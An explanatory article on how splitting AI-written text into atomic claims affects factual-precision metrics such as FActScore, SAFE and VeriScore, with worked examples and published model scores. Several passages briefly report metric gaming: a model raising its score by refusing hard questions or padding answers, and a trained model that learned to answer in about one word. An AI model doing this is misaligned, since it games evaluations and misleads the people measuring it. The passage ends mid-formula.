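# How Splitting a Text into Claims Changes Judgments of Its Factual Accuracy

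## How a text is split into claims, checked and scored

Decomposition means splitting a long AI-written text into short statements that a person or a model can check one by one. Researchers mostly call these statements "atomic facts" or "atomic claims", but "subclaim" is a safer term because many of them turn out to be false. The share of a text's subclaims that the evidence supports is its factual precision, which researchers and AI companies use to report how often a language model makes things up in long answers. This figure depends on how the text was split, as well as on the text itself and the evidence.

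Researchers split texts into claims because a long text is rarely all true or all false. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT. The average biography held about 35 subclaims in eight sentences, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single true-or-false label would treat a biography with one wrong date the same as one that was entirely invented. Earlier work had tried a third label, "partially supported", but people disagree about where partial support begins. Other researchers used a strict rule, under which a text counts as supported only if every piece of it is supported. Min and colleagues give an example of two biographies, one two-thirds right and the other one-tenth right, that would both score zero under this rule.

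Checking claim by claim gives the better biography partial credit. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, name two further benefits. The checker learns which part of the text is wrong, which is called error localization. Evidence also becomes easier to find, because a search for one date or one job has a single thing to match, while a whole sentence may need passages from several sources.

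### One biography, four steps

Suppose a model is asked about the inventor Charles Babbage and answers, "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic. He designed the Difference Engine, a calculating machine, and his work is inspiring." The first sentence is an example from Wanner and colleagues; the second is made up to add a pronoun, an aside and an opinion.

The first step is to decompose the text, or split it into claims, using a decomposer, which can be a prompt, a model or a grammatical parser. In FActScore, a metric by Min and colleagues, software splits the text into sentences and gives each one to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with eight worked examples and a request to break the sentence into independent facts. Splitting the Babbage text finely gives seven subclaims, shown here with the verdicts that a check against Wikipedia would probably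 return.

| Subclaim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Charles Babbage was French. | Not supported |
| Charles Babbage was a mathematician. | Supported |
| Charles Babbage was a philosopher. | Supported |
| Charles Babbage was a food critic. | Not supported |
| He designed the Difference Engine. | Supported |
| The Difference Engine is a calculating machine. | Supported |
| His work is inspiring. | Not supported (an opinion) |

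This list could have been different, because a designer has to choose the granularity, or how finely to split the text. "French mathematician", for example, could have stayed in one piece. Wanner and colleagues aim for high atomicity, the degree to which a subclaim states one thing that can't usefully be split further. In their scheme, each subclaim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) split less finely in *VERISCORE*. They keep a single event or state together with the details that pin it down, so the founding of Nvidia in 1993 in California is one claim. They also point out that some statements lose their meaning when broken into short facts, such as the assertion that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for later ones.

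The fifth subclaim, "He designed the Difference Engine", cannot stand alone because it does not identify "he". Decontextualization fixes this by rewriting a subclaim so that it keeps its original meaning when read by itself. FActScore skips this step, and several of its worked examples begin with "He". This does little harm in biographies, because the code that Min (2023) released gives the verifier the person's name and searches for passages on that person. One name is not enough for a text about several people. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a separate step in which a model rewrites vague references. VeriScore, the metric of Song and colleagues, gives the decomposer up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so that it can fill in names while splitting.

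A designer must also decide which statements count. "His work is inspiring" is not a verifiable claim, meaning one that evidence could show to be true or false. Song and colleagues object that FActScore and SAFE extract such statements anyway, so a model loses points for including opinions or advice. Trivially true claims, which hold for almost any subject of their kind, instead add easy points. One of FActScore's own worked examples splits a sentence about a music producer and lists as a separate fact that Willie Nelson is an artist. The sixth Babbage subclaim is true and specific, but it describes a machine when the question was about Babbage himself. A designer may keep it, drop it or give it a separate label. The designer also needs a rule for repetition. Song and colleagues' annotators found that SAFE turned one sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping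 claims and counted each separately.

Whether a claim is relevant can also depend on whether another claim is supported. Min and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia that lists three television programmes. It yields eight subclaims, of which four are supported and two, about appearances on particular programmes, are not. The remaining two state that those programmes are television shows. Annotators marked both irrelevant because they don't belong in the biography if the appearances are unsupported.

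A decomposer can also misrepresent the text. A subclaim is faithful if the source text entails it, meaning that the subclaim must be true if the text is. "Charles Babbage was an engineer" would be unfaithful because it isn't in the biography, even though it is true. The model that wrote the biography would get credit for a fact the decomposer added. Leaving out "food critic" would be a failure of coverage, the extent to which the subclaims capture the checkable content of the text, and would keep an error from being scored. Wanner and colleagues, who call faithfulness "coherence", point out that a score such as FActScore attributes both kinds of mistake to the model under test.

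The second step is to retrieve evidence. FActScore takes the five best-matching passages from the person's Wikipedia page. SAFE and VeriScore search Google instead, and VeriScore uses the subclaim as the query and reads up to ten results. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked biography claims first against web search and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia for the models that answered at length.

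In the third step, a verifier (a model or a person) decides whether the evidence supports each subclaim. FActScore's automatic version shows a model the passages and the subclaim and asks "True or False?". VeriScore begins with three outcomes (supported, contradicted, inconclusive) and merges the last two into "unsupported". When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims, the search results contradicted 2.8% of them and were inconclusive for about 42%. An unsupported subclaim is therefore usually one for which nobody found good evidence, and it may still be true.

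The fourth step, aggregation, turns the verdicts into one score or one label for the text. The strict rule is one way to do this, and FActScore and SAFE use two others.

### The FActScore formula

Write T for the number of subclaims in a text and S for the number that the knowledge source supports. The text's score is its factual precision:

f = S / T

The Babbage text scores 4/7, or 57%. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the texts it produces, counting only the prompts it responds to. This average gives a biography with ten subclaims the same weight as one with sixty.

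Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given subclaim, that every subclaim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair comes reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Most readers would object to the second one. In the Babbage text, for example, the wrong nationality lowers the score exactly as much as a wrong remark about the machine would.

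The average excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining every hard question. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of subclaims alongside the score. Irrelevant subclaims still count in the average, at least in the human-checked version, as the published figures for ChatGPT show. Averaged over all prompts, 50.0% of the total was supported, 27.5% was unsupported, 8.3% was irrelevant, and refusals made up the other 14.2%. Dividing 50.0 by the 85.8 that remain without refusals gives the published score of 58.3%, so the denominator must include the irrelevant subclaims. The automatic version has no "irrelevant" label and checks only whether a subclaim is true, so the subclaim about the calculating machine counts as supported.

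Many descriptions of FActScore mention a penalty for short answers. The formula in the paper has none; it appears in Min's code, which applies it by default. If a text has fewer than ten subclaims, the code multiplies its score by

exp(1 − 10/T)

With seven subclaims, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.65, which lowers the Babbage text from 57% to 37%. With five, it multiplies the score by 0.37, and a text with one subclaim loses almost its entire score. According to the notes to the code, ten subclaims are roughly two sentences, and the penalty will not usually change how models rank. Users can turn the penalty off. They can also turn on automatic detection of refusals, which is off by default, but even without it the code leaves out any text from which it extracts no subclaims. Two research groups can therefore both report a "FActScore" but have calculated it with different settings.

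### SAFE and F1@K

The penalty is a rough answer to a real weakness. Precision alone rewards a model for saying one safe thing and stopping. SAFE's answer is to add a recall term, which measures how much the text gives the reader. A model first checks whether each subclaim is relevant to the question, and SAFE sets the irrelevant ones aside, so T now counts only relevant subclaims and S the supported ones among them. The designer picks a number K, the count of supported facts that a full answer ought to contain. Then

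P = S / T

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1 is the harmonic mean of P and R, so it is low if either of them is low. Because R is capped, supported facts beyond the K-th don't raise it. Song and colleagues adopt this measure from SAFE for VeriScore. Their printed definition of S includes an extra division by the number of claims. This is evidently a slip, since P would then divide by that number twice. Amatya and colleagues give the formula without the extra division, as does *FactCorrector* (2026).

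Suppose the relevance check removes the subclaim about the calculating machine from the Babbage list. Three of the remaining six subclaims have support, so P is 0.5. If K is 20, R is 0.15 and F1@K is 0.23. If K is 3, R is 1 and F1@K for the same text is 0.67.

K represents a judgment about how long a good answer should be. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted per answer across all the models tested in a given domain, so each model's score depends on which other models are included. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Song and colleagues also report that the relevance check discards verifiable claims along with irrelevant ones, and VeriScore omits it.

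### Origins, and what is in use now

In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed judging summaries by "content units", short pieces of meaning that annotators identify in several human-written summaries of the same material. A unit gets more weight if it appears in more of those summaries. FActScore adopted the idea of small content units but weights them all equally.

FActScore and WiCE brought decomposition to its current form in 2023. WiCE, a dataset by Kamoi and colleagues, deals with human-written text. Wanner and colleagues describe it as labelling subclaims as supported, partly supported or unsupported by reference documents, and deriving a label for the whole claim from the subclaim labels. SAFE and VeriScore followed in 2024.

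All of these methods are still in use. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt FActScore with openly available models for both splitting and verifying. Ten older models scored well below their original results (GPT-4 fell from 73.1 to 50.1) but kept the same order. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) uses FActScore's biographies for testing. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE and VeriScore as baselines, along with two faster methods derived from them: VeriFastScore, which extracts and verifies claims in roughly a single pass of one model, and FaStFact, which extracts claims from larger chunks of text and searches less often.

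Other recent variants each change one part of the procedure. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts subclaims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and treats the last three as unsupported. *TriQua* (2026) gives partial credit within a claim, so a statement that is correct except for the year still earns some credit. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces the fixed K with a set of facts relevant to the question and measures how many of them the answer covers.

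Researchers also use these scores to train models. Amatya and colleagues examined five methods for making models more factual, three of which reward a model using a version of these formulas. One uses plain precision, another uses SAFE's F1 with K at 100, and the third uses S/(1 + T). In their own tests, they gave a precision of zero to any response with no extracted claims. A model trained by one of the other two methods had learned to answer in about one word, and excluding its responses with no extracted claims would have raised its precision on one benchmark from 0.10 to 0.78.

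AI companies run the procedure on their own products. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer. Other instances of o3, with web access, then checked the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The published prompt settles most of the decisions from the Babbage example: each claim must be a self-contained sentence with its pronouns replaced, fiction does not count, and a repeated claim is listed once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. The second rate uses the strict rule again, since one false claim counts against the whole response.

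## What the arithmetic of the score implies

The decomposer affects both numbers in the formula for factual precision, the supported subclaims (S) and the total (T), so the score can change while the text stays the same. The table shows four ways of splitting an invented sentence, "Ada Lovell was an Irish chemist born in Cork in 1902", with the false subclaims in italics. In this example, only the year is wrong and the verifier never makes a mistake.

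| Split | Subclaims about Ada Lovell | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *the whole sentence* | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Separate facts | was Irish; was a chemist; was born in Cork; *was born in 1902* | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Separate facts and two trivial ones | the same four; was a person; was born | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Cumulative list | was a chemist; was an Irish chemist; was an Irish chemist born in Cork; *was an Irish chemist born in Cork in 1902*; *was born in 1902* | 3 of 5 | 60% |

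All four lists are faithful, since each subclaim follows from the sentence. They also all cover everything in the sentence, so the differences come entirely from the counting.

Every subclaim counts equally, whether it is filler or worth knowing, so adding true details raises the score. If a decomposer adds k true subclaims to a list, the score rises from S/T to (S + k)/(T + k). Sixteen more true facts about Lovell would raise her score from 3/4 to 19/20, or 95%, with the year still wrong. (A model can also pad its answers on purpose, which is a matter for adversarial tests.) Bundling facts into one subclaim can lower the score. If the decomposer keeps "born in Cork in 1902" as one subclaim, the correct city is marked wrong along with the year, and the score is 2/3.

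A fact repeated across several claims counts more than once in the score. In the cumulative list, the wrong year appears in two of the five entries and Lovell's profession in four. Wanner and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran FActScore's decomposer on a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Many of the subclaims repeated an earlier one and added a detail. They traced this to the worked examples in FActScore's prompt, which do the same. Combining details in one claim also makes errors harder to locate. If "was an Irish chemist born in Cork in 1902" is judged "not supported", the verdict doesn't show which of the four details is at fault.

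The formula also doesn't account for how serious an error is. Suppose the year were right and Lovell had really been a novelist. Most people would call that a worse mistake in a short biography, but the four separate facts would still score 75%. The cumulative list would fall to 20%, because only "was born in 1902" would still be correct. The score falls that far because the list starts with her occupation, not because the error is more serious. If the list started with the year, a wrong year would lower the score just as much.

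### Whether a smallest unit exists

None of this would matter much if every sentence had one correct list of smallest parts. Wanner and colleagues look for such a list in philosophy. Their rule of one property or one relation per subclaim comes from Bertrand Russell, who held in lectures published in 1918 that such facts about "individuals" make up all other facts. Wanner and colleagues count events as individuals too, along with people and things. This follows an approach to the logic of sentences that Donald Davidson began in 1967. In its later "neo-Davidsonian" form, a sentence becomes a series of conditions joined by "and", each about one individual or a pair of them. With a for Ada Lovell and e for the event of her birth, the example becomes:

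Irish(a) and Chemist(a) and Birth(e) and Subject(e, a) and Place(e, Cork) and Year(e, 1902)

Five of the six conditions hold, so the score is again 83%. Birth(e) and Subject(e, a) together mean that Lovell was born, so under this analysis that statement, which looked like padding in the table, is a proper part of the sentence.

However, the conditions are hard to check one at a time. "The place was Cork" is meaningless without the event that took place there. To make it a full claim, a decomposer has to restore Lovell and her birth, so both "was born in Cork" and "was born in 1902" include the fact that she was born. To guide such decisions, Wanner and colleagues split 21 sentences by hand and give some of them as examples to the model that does the splitting. They also limit the theory by not treating existence as a property, which excludes "Ada Lovell existed", and by not requiring subclaims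 to be independent of one another.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had a similar theory of "elementary propositions", but he required them to be independent. He later gave up the theory, partly because "this spot is red" rules out "this spot is blue", although both look elementary. Wanner and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping the requirement. As a result, nothing in the definition prevents a list from counting the same content twice.

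Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) object in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that splitting has no clear endpoint. Their example is "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". Almost anyone would split this into one claim per state, but a decomposer could also list the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has some kind of ban, and that California exists. They conclude that atomicity is not a useful standard, and instead judge a list of claims by entailment, coverage and decontextualization.

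The objection is only partly right. "California exists" is more a consequence of the original sentence than a part of it, and every sentence has endless consequences. A designer could forbid any subclaim that follows from another on the same list. That rule would remove "California exists", as well as "was born" and most of the cumulative list from the Lovell example. It would stop repetition, but it would not determine how finely to split a sentence, because it would still allow either the unsplit sentence, which scores 0%, or the four separate facts, which score 75%.

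How finely to split a date can be an arbitrary choice. Wanner and colleagues compared several decomposers on a sentence giving the date of Alfred Hitchcock's death, and none of them separated the day, month and year. If only the year had been wrong, the date would have scored 0 of 1 as a single claim and 2 of 3 as three claims.

The proposed measures of a good decomposition do not pick out one list either. Wanner and colleagues rate a decomposer by its DecompScore, the average number per text of subclaims that the source sentences support. They reason that a finer and more complete list will be longer. On the Lovell sentence, the plain list scores 4, the cumulative list 5 and the list with the trivial facts 6, so the padded list ranks highest. Wanner and colleagues supplement the count by reading sample lists for atomicity and coverage, and they admit that the best DecompScore for a given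 passage is hard to determine. The three criteria of Metropolitansky and Larson do not separate the lists, since all four Lovell lists would pass them, with scores from 0% to 83%.

### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Some ways of combining verdicts depend much less on the split than averaging does. They are easiest to compare when the verifier returns a degree of support instead of a yes or no. WiCE's method, for example, gives each subclaim an entailment score and combines these into a score for the whole claim. Suppose a verifier gives every true subclaim about Lovell 0.9 and every false one 0.1. The harmonic mean in the table is the number of subclaims divided by the sum of 1/score over all of them. (This differs from F1@K, which takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall.) Under the strict rule, every subclaim must score above 0.5.

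| Split | Average | Harmonic mean | Minimum | All must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Fails |
| Separate facts | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Fails |
| Separate facts and two trivial ones | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.10 | Fails |
| Cumulative list | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.10 | Fails |

The minimum and the strict rule give the same result for every split. This holds in general if the verifier is perfect and the subclaims are faithful and together say everything the text says, because a split then contains a false subclaim exactly when the text contains an error. The harmonic mean falls between the average and the minimum. A single low score lowers it sharply, but padding still raises it. If true subclaims score 1 and false ones score 0, a single false subclaim makes the harmonic mean zero, so it is equivalent to the strict rule.

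Stability has a cost. The minimum gives no partial credit, and it makes long texts very hard to pass. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n claims is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 18% for 10 claims, 55% for 40 and 87% for 100. A model would have to reduce its error rate per claim to about 0.13% for 95% of its 40-claim answers to be free of errors.

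Errors are rarely independent, though. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many facts wrong at once. If 2% of all claims in a large set of 40-claim answers are wrong, there are 0.8 errors per answer on average. The share of answers containing an error can then be anywhere from 2%, if the errors all fall in answers that are entirely wrong, to 80%, if no two errors fall in the same answer.

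The same formula applies to a verifier's own mistakes. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true subclaims, and its errors are independent, a perfectly accurate text will fail the strict rule 18% of the time when cut into 10 pieces and 55% of the time when cut into 40. Precision would drop by only two percentage points on average in both cases. In practice, then, finer splitting makes the strict rule harsher.

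### Claim-level and answer-level rates in company reports

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reports both a claim-level and an answer-level error rate for the same answers. OpenAI had a model with web access look for errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The claim-level rate counts any error, minor or major, while the answer-level rate counts only answers with at least one major error, which is a simple way to give major errors more weight. The figures are in the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

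| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Per claim, o3 is very slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but it is slightly less accurate per answer. It also made more claims per answer, which would be enough to produce a reversal like this, but so would a larger share of major errors.

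Readers cannot calculate the answer-level error rates from the claim-level rates, or the reverse. If errors were independent, the claim-level rates and the number of claims would imply at least one error of some kind in about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and about 70% of o3's. The published answer-level rates are far lower, partly because they leave out minor errors and perhaps also because errors cluster in certain answers.

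All these figures depend on the grading model's list of claims. The prompts OpenAI printed in the card are those for its tests on public benchmarks, and their worked example splits two sentences on Barack Obama into six claims. It keeps nationality and occupation together in "Barack Obama is an American politician" but makes "is an attorney" a separate claim. A decomposer that followed this example would probably split the Lovell sentence into "an Irish chemist", "born in Cork" and "born in 1902", which would give a score of 67%. The instructions also guard against bad extraction by forbidding the checker to count an error when evidence contradicts a claim as listed but not the answer it came from.

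When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it explained that claim-level error rates are far lower than answer-level ones because most answers contain many claims. The model's system card again reported both rates, which the news site Aigazine gives as 0.8% of claims incorrect and 5.8% of answers with a major error. For the older GPT-5 Thinking, the site gives 1.1% and 7.3%, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the August chart. If the site's figures are right, the claim-level rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier value while the answer-level rate rose by about half. Something other than accuracy must have changed between the two tests, such as the prompts, the grader or the way the grader listed claims. Rates from different system cards are therefore not comparable, even for nominally the same model.

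The two rates can also show different amounts of improvement between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. As a hypothetical example, if the error rate per claim fell from 5% to 4% while answers grew from 20 claims to 25, the chance of an error somewhere in the answer would stay at 64%. That change would help a reader who wants a single fact from the answer, but not one who needs the whole answer to be right.

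For GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI replaced the claim-level rate on these flagged conversations with a measure of whether the model repeats the specific error the user had reported, which doesn't require a list of claims. The August update returned to reporting claims and answers, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, again gives the rate of answers with any error and the rate of repeated errors.

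Even "the percentage of claims that are wrong" can be calculated in two ways. For Grok 4.1, in November 2025, xAI calculated the percentage of "atomic claims" with major or minor errors in each answer and then averaged over answers, as FActScore does. The alternative is to pool the claims from all answers and calculate one percentage. Suppose one answer has 2 claims and another has 38, with a single error in each. Pooling gives 2 wrong out of 40, or 5%. Averaging over answers gives 26%, because the short answer counts as much as the long one. VentureBeat reported that xAI's rate fell from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% for Grok 4.1, but these figures can't be compared with a pooled rate from another company.

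Other tests avoid the problem by using questions whose answers each need only one verdict. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic counted whole answers to factual questions that its Mythos 5.1 model had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, which left its net score slightly lower.

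## The same texts scored with different splitting methods

The invented sentence about Ada Lovell scored anywhere from 0% to 83%, depending on how it was split. On real biographies the differences are usually much smaller, as long as the decomposer produces sensible claims. The main evidence comes from Wanner and colleagues, who used 6,000 biographies released by Min and colleagues, in which 12 language models each wrote about the same 500 people. They scored every biography several times, changing only the decomposer.

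Wanner and colleagues compared six decomposers. Three are prompts taken from FActScore, WiCE and a paper by Sihao Chen and colleagues. A fourth prompt also gives the model a grammatical parse of the sentence. The fifth, PredPatt, is a rule-based parser that picks out each predicate (roughly, a verb or description) and the things it applies to. A language model turned the fragments it returns into sentences. The last is Wanner and colleagues' own prompt, R-ND, whose worked examples follow their rule of one property or one relation per subclaim. The language model used for decomposition was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023. The verifier, built around a fine-tuned LLaMA model, was the same for all six.

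| Decomposer | Subclaims per biography | Subclaims the source sentence supports | Average score | Average score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% | 37.2% |
| Prompt with a parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% | 37.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| Chen's prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% | 37.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% | 27.6% |
| R-ND | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% | 35.6% |

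The scores are averages over the 12 models. "After filtering" means after removing the subclaims that the source sentence does not support.

R-ND produces more than twice as many subclaims as WiCE's prompt, but both average 33.0%. The prompts in between score slightly higher, so the score does not rise or fall steadily with the number of subclaims. All five averages are within 2.3 points of each other. The differences are larger for the better models. GPT-4's biographies score 56.1% with Chen's prompt and 51.1% with R-ND, while those of the weakest model, StableLM 7B, vary by about two points across the prompts.

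### Why finer splitting can move the score either way

One of the test sentences shows how this happens. GPT-4 wrote that John Nash was naturally good at mathematics from a young age, and that in 1948 he earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in mathematics at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. Wanner and colleagues print the list of claims that each decomposer made from this sentence, along with one they wrote by hand. The table shows the scores four of these lists would get if only one detail were wrong and the verifier made no mistakes.

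| Split | Subclaims | Score if the year is wrong | Score if the institution is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE's prompt | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| FActScore's prompt | 9 | 89% | 67% |
| R-ND | 9 | 67% | 89% |
| By hand | 12 | 83% | 83% |

In FActScore's cumulative list, the year comes last and appears in only one subclaim, while three subclaims mention that Nash's degrees came from Carnegie. R-ND's list mentions Carnegie once and the year three times. The lists are the same length, so which one gives the lower score depends on which detail is wrong. Over thousands of sentences, many of these differences probably cancel out, which would explain why the averages are so close.

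They do not cancel out completely, since R-ND gives GPT-4 and ChatGPT lower scores than the other prompts do. One possible reason is that R-ND's worked examples include statements that a sentence implies but an encyclopedia is unlikely to spell out, such as that the astronaut Michael Collins was born before the year of his Apollo mission. A verifier that checks claims against a few Wikipedia passages could easily reject a true claim of this kind.

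### Faulty subclaims and refusals

Comparing PredPatt with FActScore's prompt separates the effect of bad subclaims from the effect of granularity. The two methods produce almost exactly the same number of subclaims, but PredPatt's average score is 11 points lower. It produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from the Nash sentence and "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Source sentences support only 86% of PredPatt's subclaims, compared with 94% to 98% for the prompts.

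Wanner and colleagues recommend filtering out such subclaims, but this only narrows the gap between PredPatt and FActScore's prompt from 11.2 points to 10.4. Most of the gap must come from subclaims that pass the filter but aren't supported by Wikipedia. "Rights are civil" may be one of them, because it arguably follows from the phrase "civil rights" but wouldn't appear in any biography.

Filtering raises the average for all six decomposers by 2.6 to 4.2 points. Wanner and colleagues conclude that subclaims unfaithful to the source also tend to lack support in Wikipedia. That is probably true, but much of the increase seems to come from refusals. The released texts include replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information on a person named...", and the decomposers split these like any other text.

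With FActScore's prompt, filtering removes fewer than 2% of the subclaims from ChatGPT's biographies but raises the score from 52.2% to 59.9%. If the removed subclaims were spread evenly over the biographies, the score could rise only to about 53%. Refusals could explain the larger rise. A refusal contains few subclaims but counts as a whole text in the average, and FActScore's code skips it if the filter removes all of its subclaims. In Min and colleagues' human-checked sample, ChatGPT refused 14.2% of prompts. If the same share of texts here were refusals that scored zero, skipping them would raise the average from 52.2% to 60.8%, which is close to the filtered score.

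With FActScore's prompt, Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, rises from eighth place to fifth when refusals are removed. Switching between any two of the five prompts moves no model that far. Researchers who compare splitting methods should therefore remove refusals first.

Unfaithful subclaims may also be less of a problem with newer decomposers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports that two of its authors checked 410 model-extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated its source. The claims came from only 15 answers, though, and the check didn't measure how many of the claims were worth verifying.

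### When the ranking of models changes

All 12 models rank in the same order under four of the six splitting methods (FActScore's prompt, Chen's, the one that uses a parse, and R-ND). Under the other two, some models near the top switch places.

| Decomposer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 55.9% | 52.2% | 46.9% | 43.6% |
| WiCE's prompt | 54.8% | 51.4% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
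| PredPatt | 35.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% | 31.5% |
| FActScore's prompt, filtered | 62.0% | 59.9% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| WiCE's prompt, filtered | 61.4% | 60.2% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| PredPatt, filtered | 43.8% | 45.1% | 39.4% | 34.3% |

With PredPatt, GPT-4 drops from first place to third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, an early open model. Filtering moves GPT-4 back ahead of Alpaca but not ChatGPT. Since PredPatt produces so many poor subclaims, this change in ranking casts more doubt on PredPatt than on GPT-4's accuracy.

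Nearly all the subclaims produced with WiCE's prompt are faithful. Even so, Alpaca 65B scores slightly below InstructGPT with this prompt, but more than three points above it with FActScore's. The cause is probably FActScore's length penalty, which lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten subclaims, rather than a direct effect of coarse splitting. Alpaca 65B's short biographies average 16.9 subclaims with FActScore's prompt but only 10.9 with WiCE's, so many must have fewer than ten with WiCE's. A biography with eight subclaims loses 22% of its score to the penalty. With FActScore's prompt, the same biography would have about twelve subclaims and lose nothing.

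The filtered scores fit this explanation. With WiCE's prompt, filtering removes less than 1% of Alpaca 65B's subclaims, yet the score rises by 4.2 points and the reversal disappears. Refusals cannot be the reason, because the same texts gain only 0.7 points when filtered after FActScore's prompt. Most likely, the penalty applied only to the unfiltered scores. This is an inference from the published numbers, but if it is right, the reversal came from a code setting whose effect depends on granularity, and switching off the penalty would remove the reversal.

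Even smaller changes to the splitting method can reverse the ranking of models with nearly equal scores. With FActScore's prompt, Vicuna 7B scores higher than Vicuna 13B, at 35.2% to 34.1%. When Wanner and colleagues ran this prompt with one fixed worked example instead of seven, Vicuna 13B scored higher, at 35.7% to 34.9%.

### Worked examples matter more than instructions

In this experiment, FActScore's prompt and Chen's prompt averaged 32.6 and 32.9 subclaims per biography, and their lists for the Nash sentence are practically identical. The two prompts had the same worked examples here but different instructions. FActScore's instruction was to break a sentence into "independent facts", and Chen's was to "split the sentence as much as possible", which ought to give a longer list.

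R-ND has a plain instruction much like FActScore's, and its examples use the same sentences, but Wanner and colleagues split those sentences again by hand, more finely. This raised the number of subclaims by a third. The number of examples had little effect. Cutting the fixed ones from seven to one added 1.3 subclaims per biography and left the average score at 35.3%.

A model copies the style of splitting in the examples it is given, so the practical way to get a certain granularity is to include examples of it. However, Wanner and colleagues tested this with a single model from 2023, and newer models that follow instructions more closely might respond more to the wording of the instructions.

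### Whether more supported subclaims mean a better split

The third column of the first table gives DecompScore, Wanner and colleagues' measure of a decomposer's quality. It is the number of subclaims that the same LLaMA-based model judges to be supported, using the source sentence as evidence instead of Wikipedia. R-ND scores highest, at 42.3, and WiCE's prompt scores lowest, at 20.0. A separate model trained to recognize entailment gave almost the same counts, with a correlation of 0.998.

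The counts seem sound, but a high count does not show that a split is good. Huang (2025) objects in *DecMetrics* that a decomposer could earn a very high score by repeatedly paraphrasing the same facts, and that the count does not measure whether the list is complete. The Nash sentence supports both objections. R-ND's nine subclaims include the year three times, while WiCE's four subclaims cover essentially everything in the sentence.

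A follow-up experiment suggests that R-ND often produces duplicate subclaims. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) used the same biographies and applied Core, a filter that selects informative, non-duplicate subclaims. R-ND's average fell from 43.5 subclaims to 24.0, but its score hardly changed, from 33.0% to 32.3%. The average for another decomposer, a prompt for GPT-4o mini, fell from 36.0 subclaims to 22.4, so the gap between the two methods shrank from 7.5 subclaims to 1.6.

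Core is imperfect at identifying redundant claims. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) found that on medical answers it removed about 40% of the claims and did not distinguish valid ones from invalid ones. Some of the subclaims it removed from the biographies may therefore have been useful. Even so, much of R-ND's advantage on DecompScore appears to come from producing more redundant subclaims.

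Huang proposes three measures to replace the count. Completeness is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the subclaims taken together support the original text. Correctness is the share of subclaims that the original text entails. The third, semantic entropy, is meant to catch repetition. It puts subclaims into the same cluster C if one entails the other, and then calculates

−Σ P(C) log P(C)

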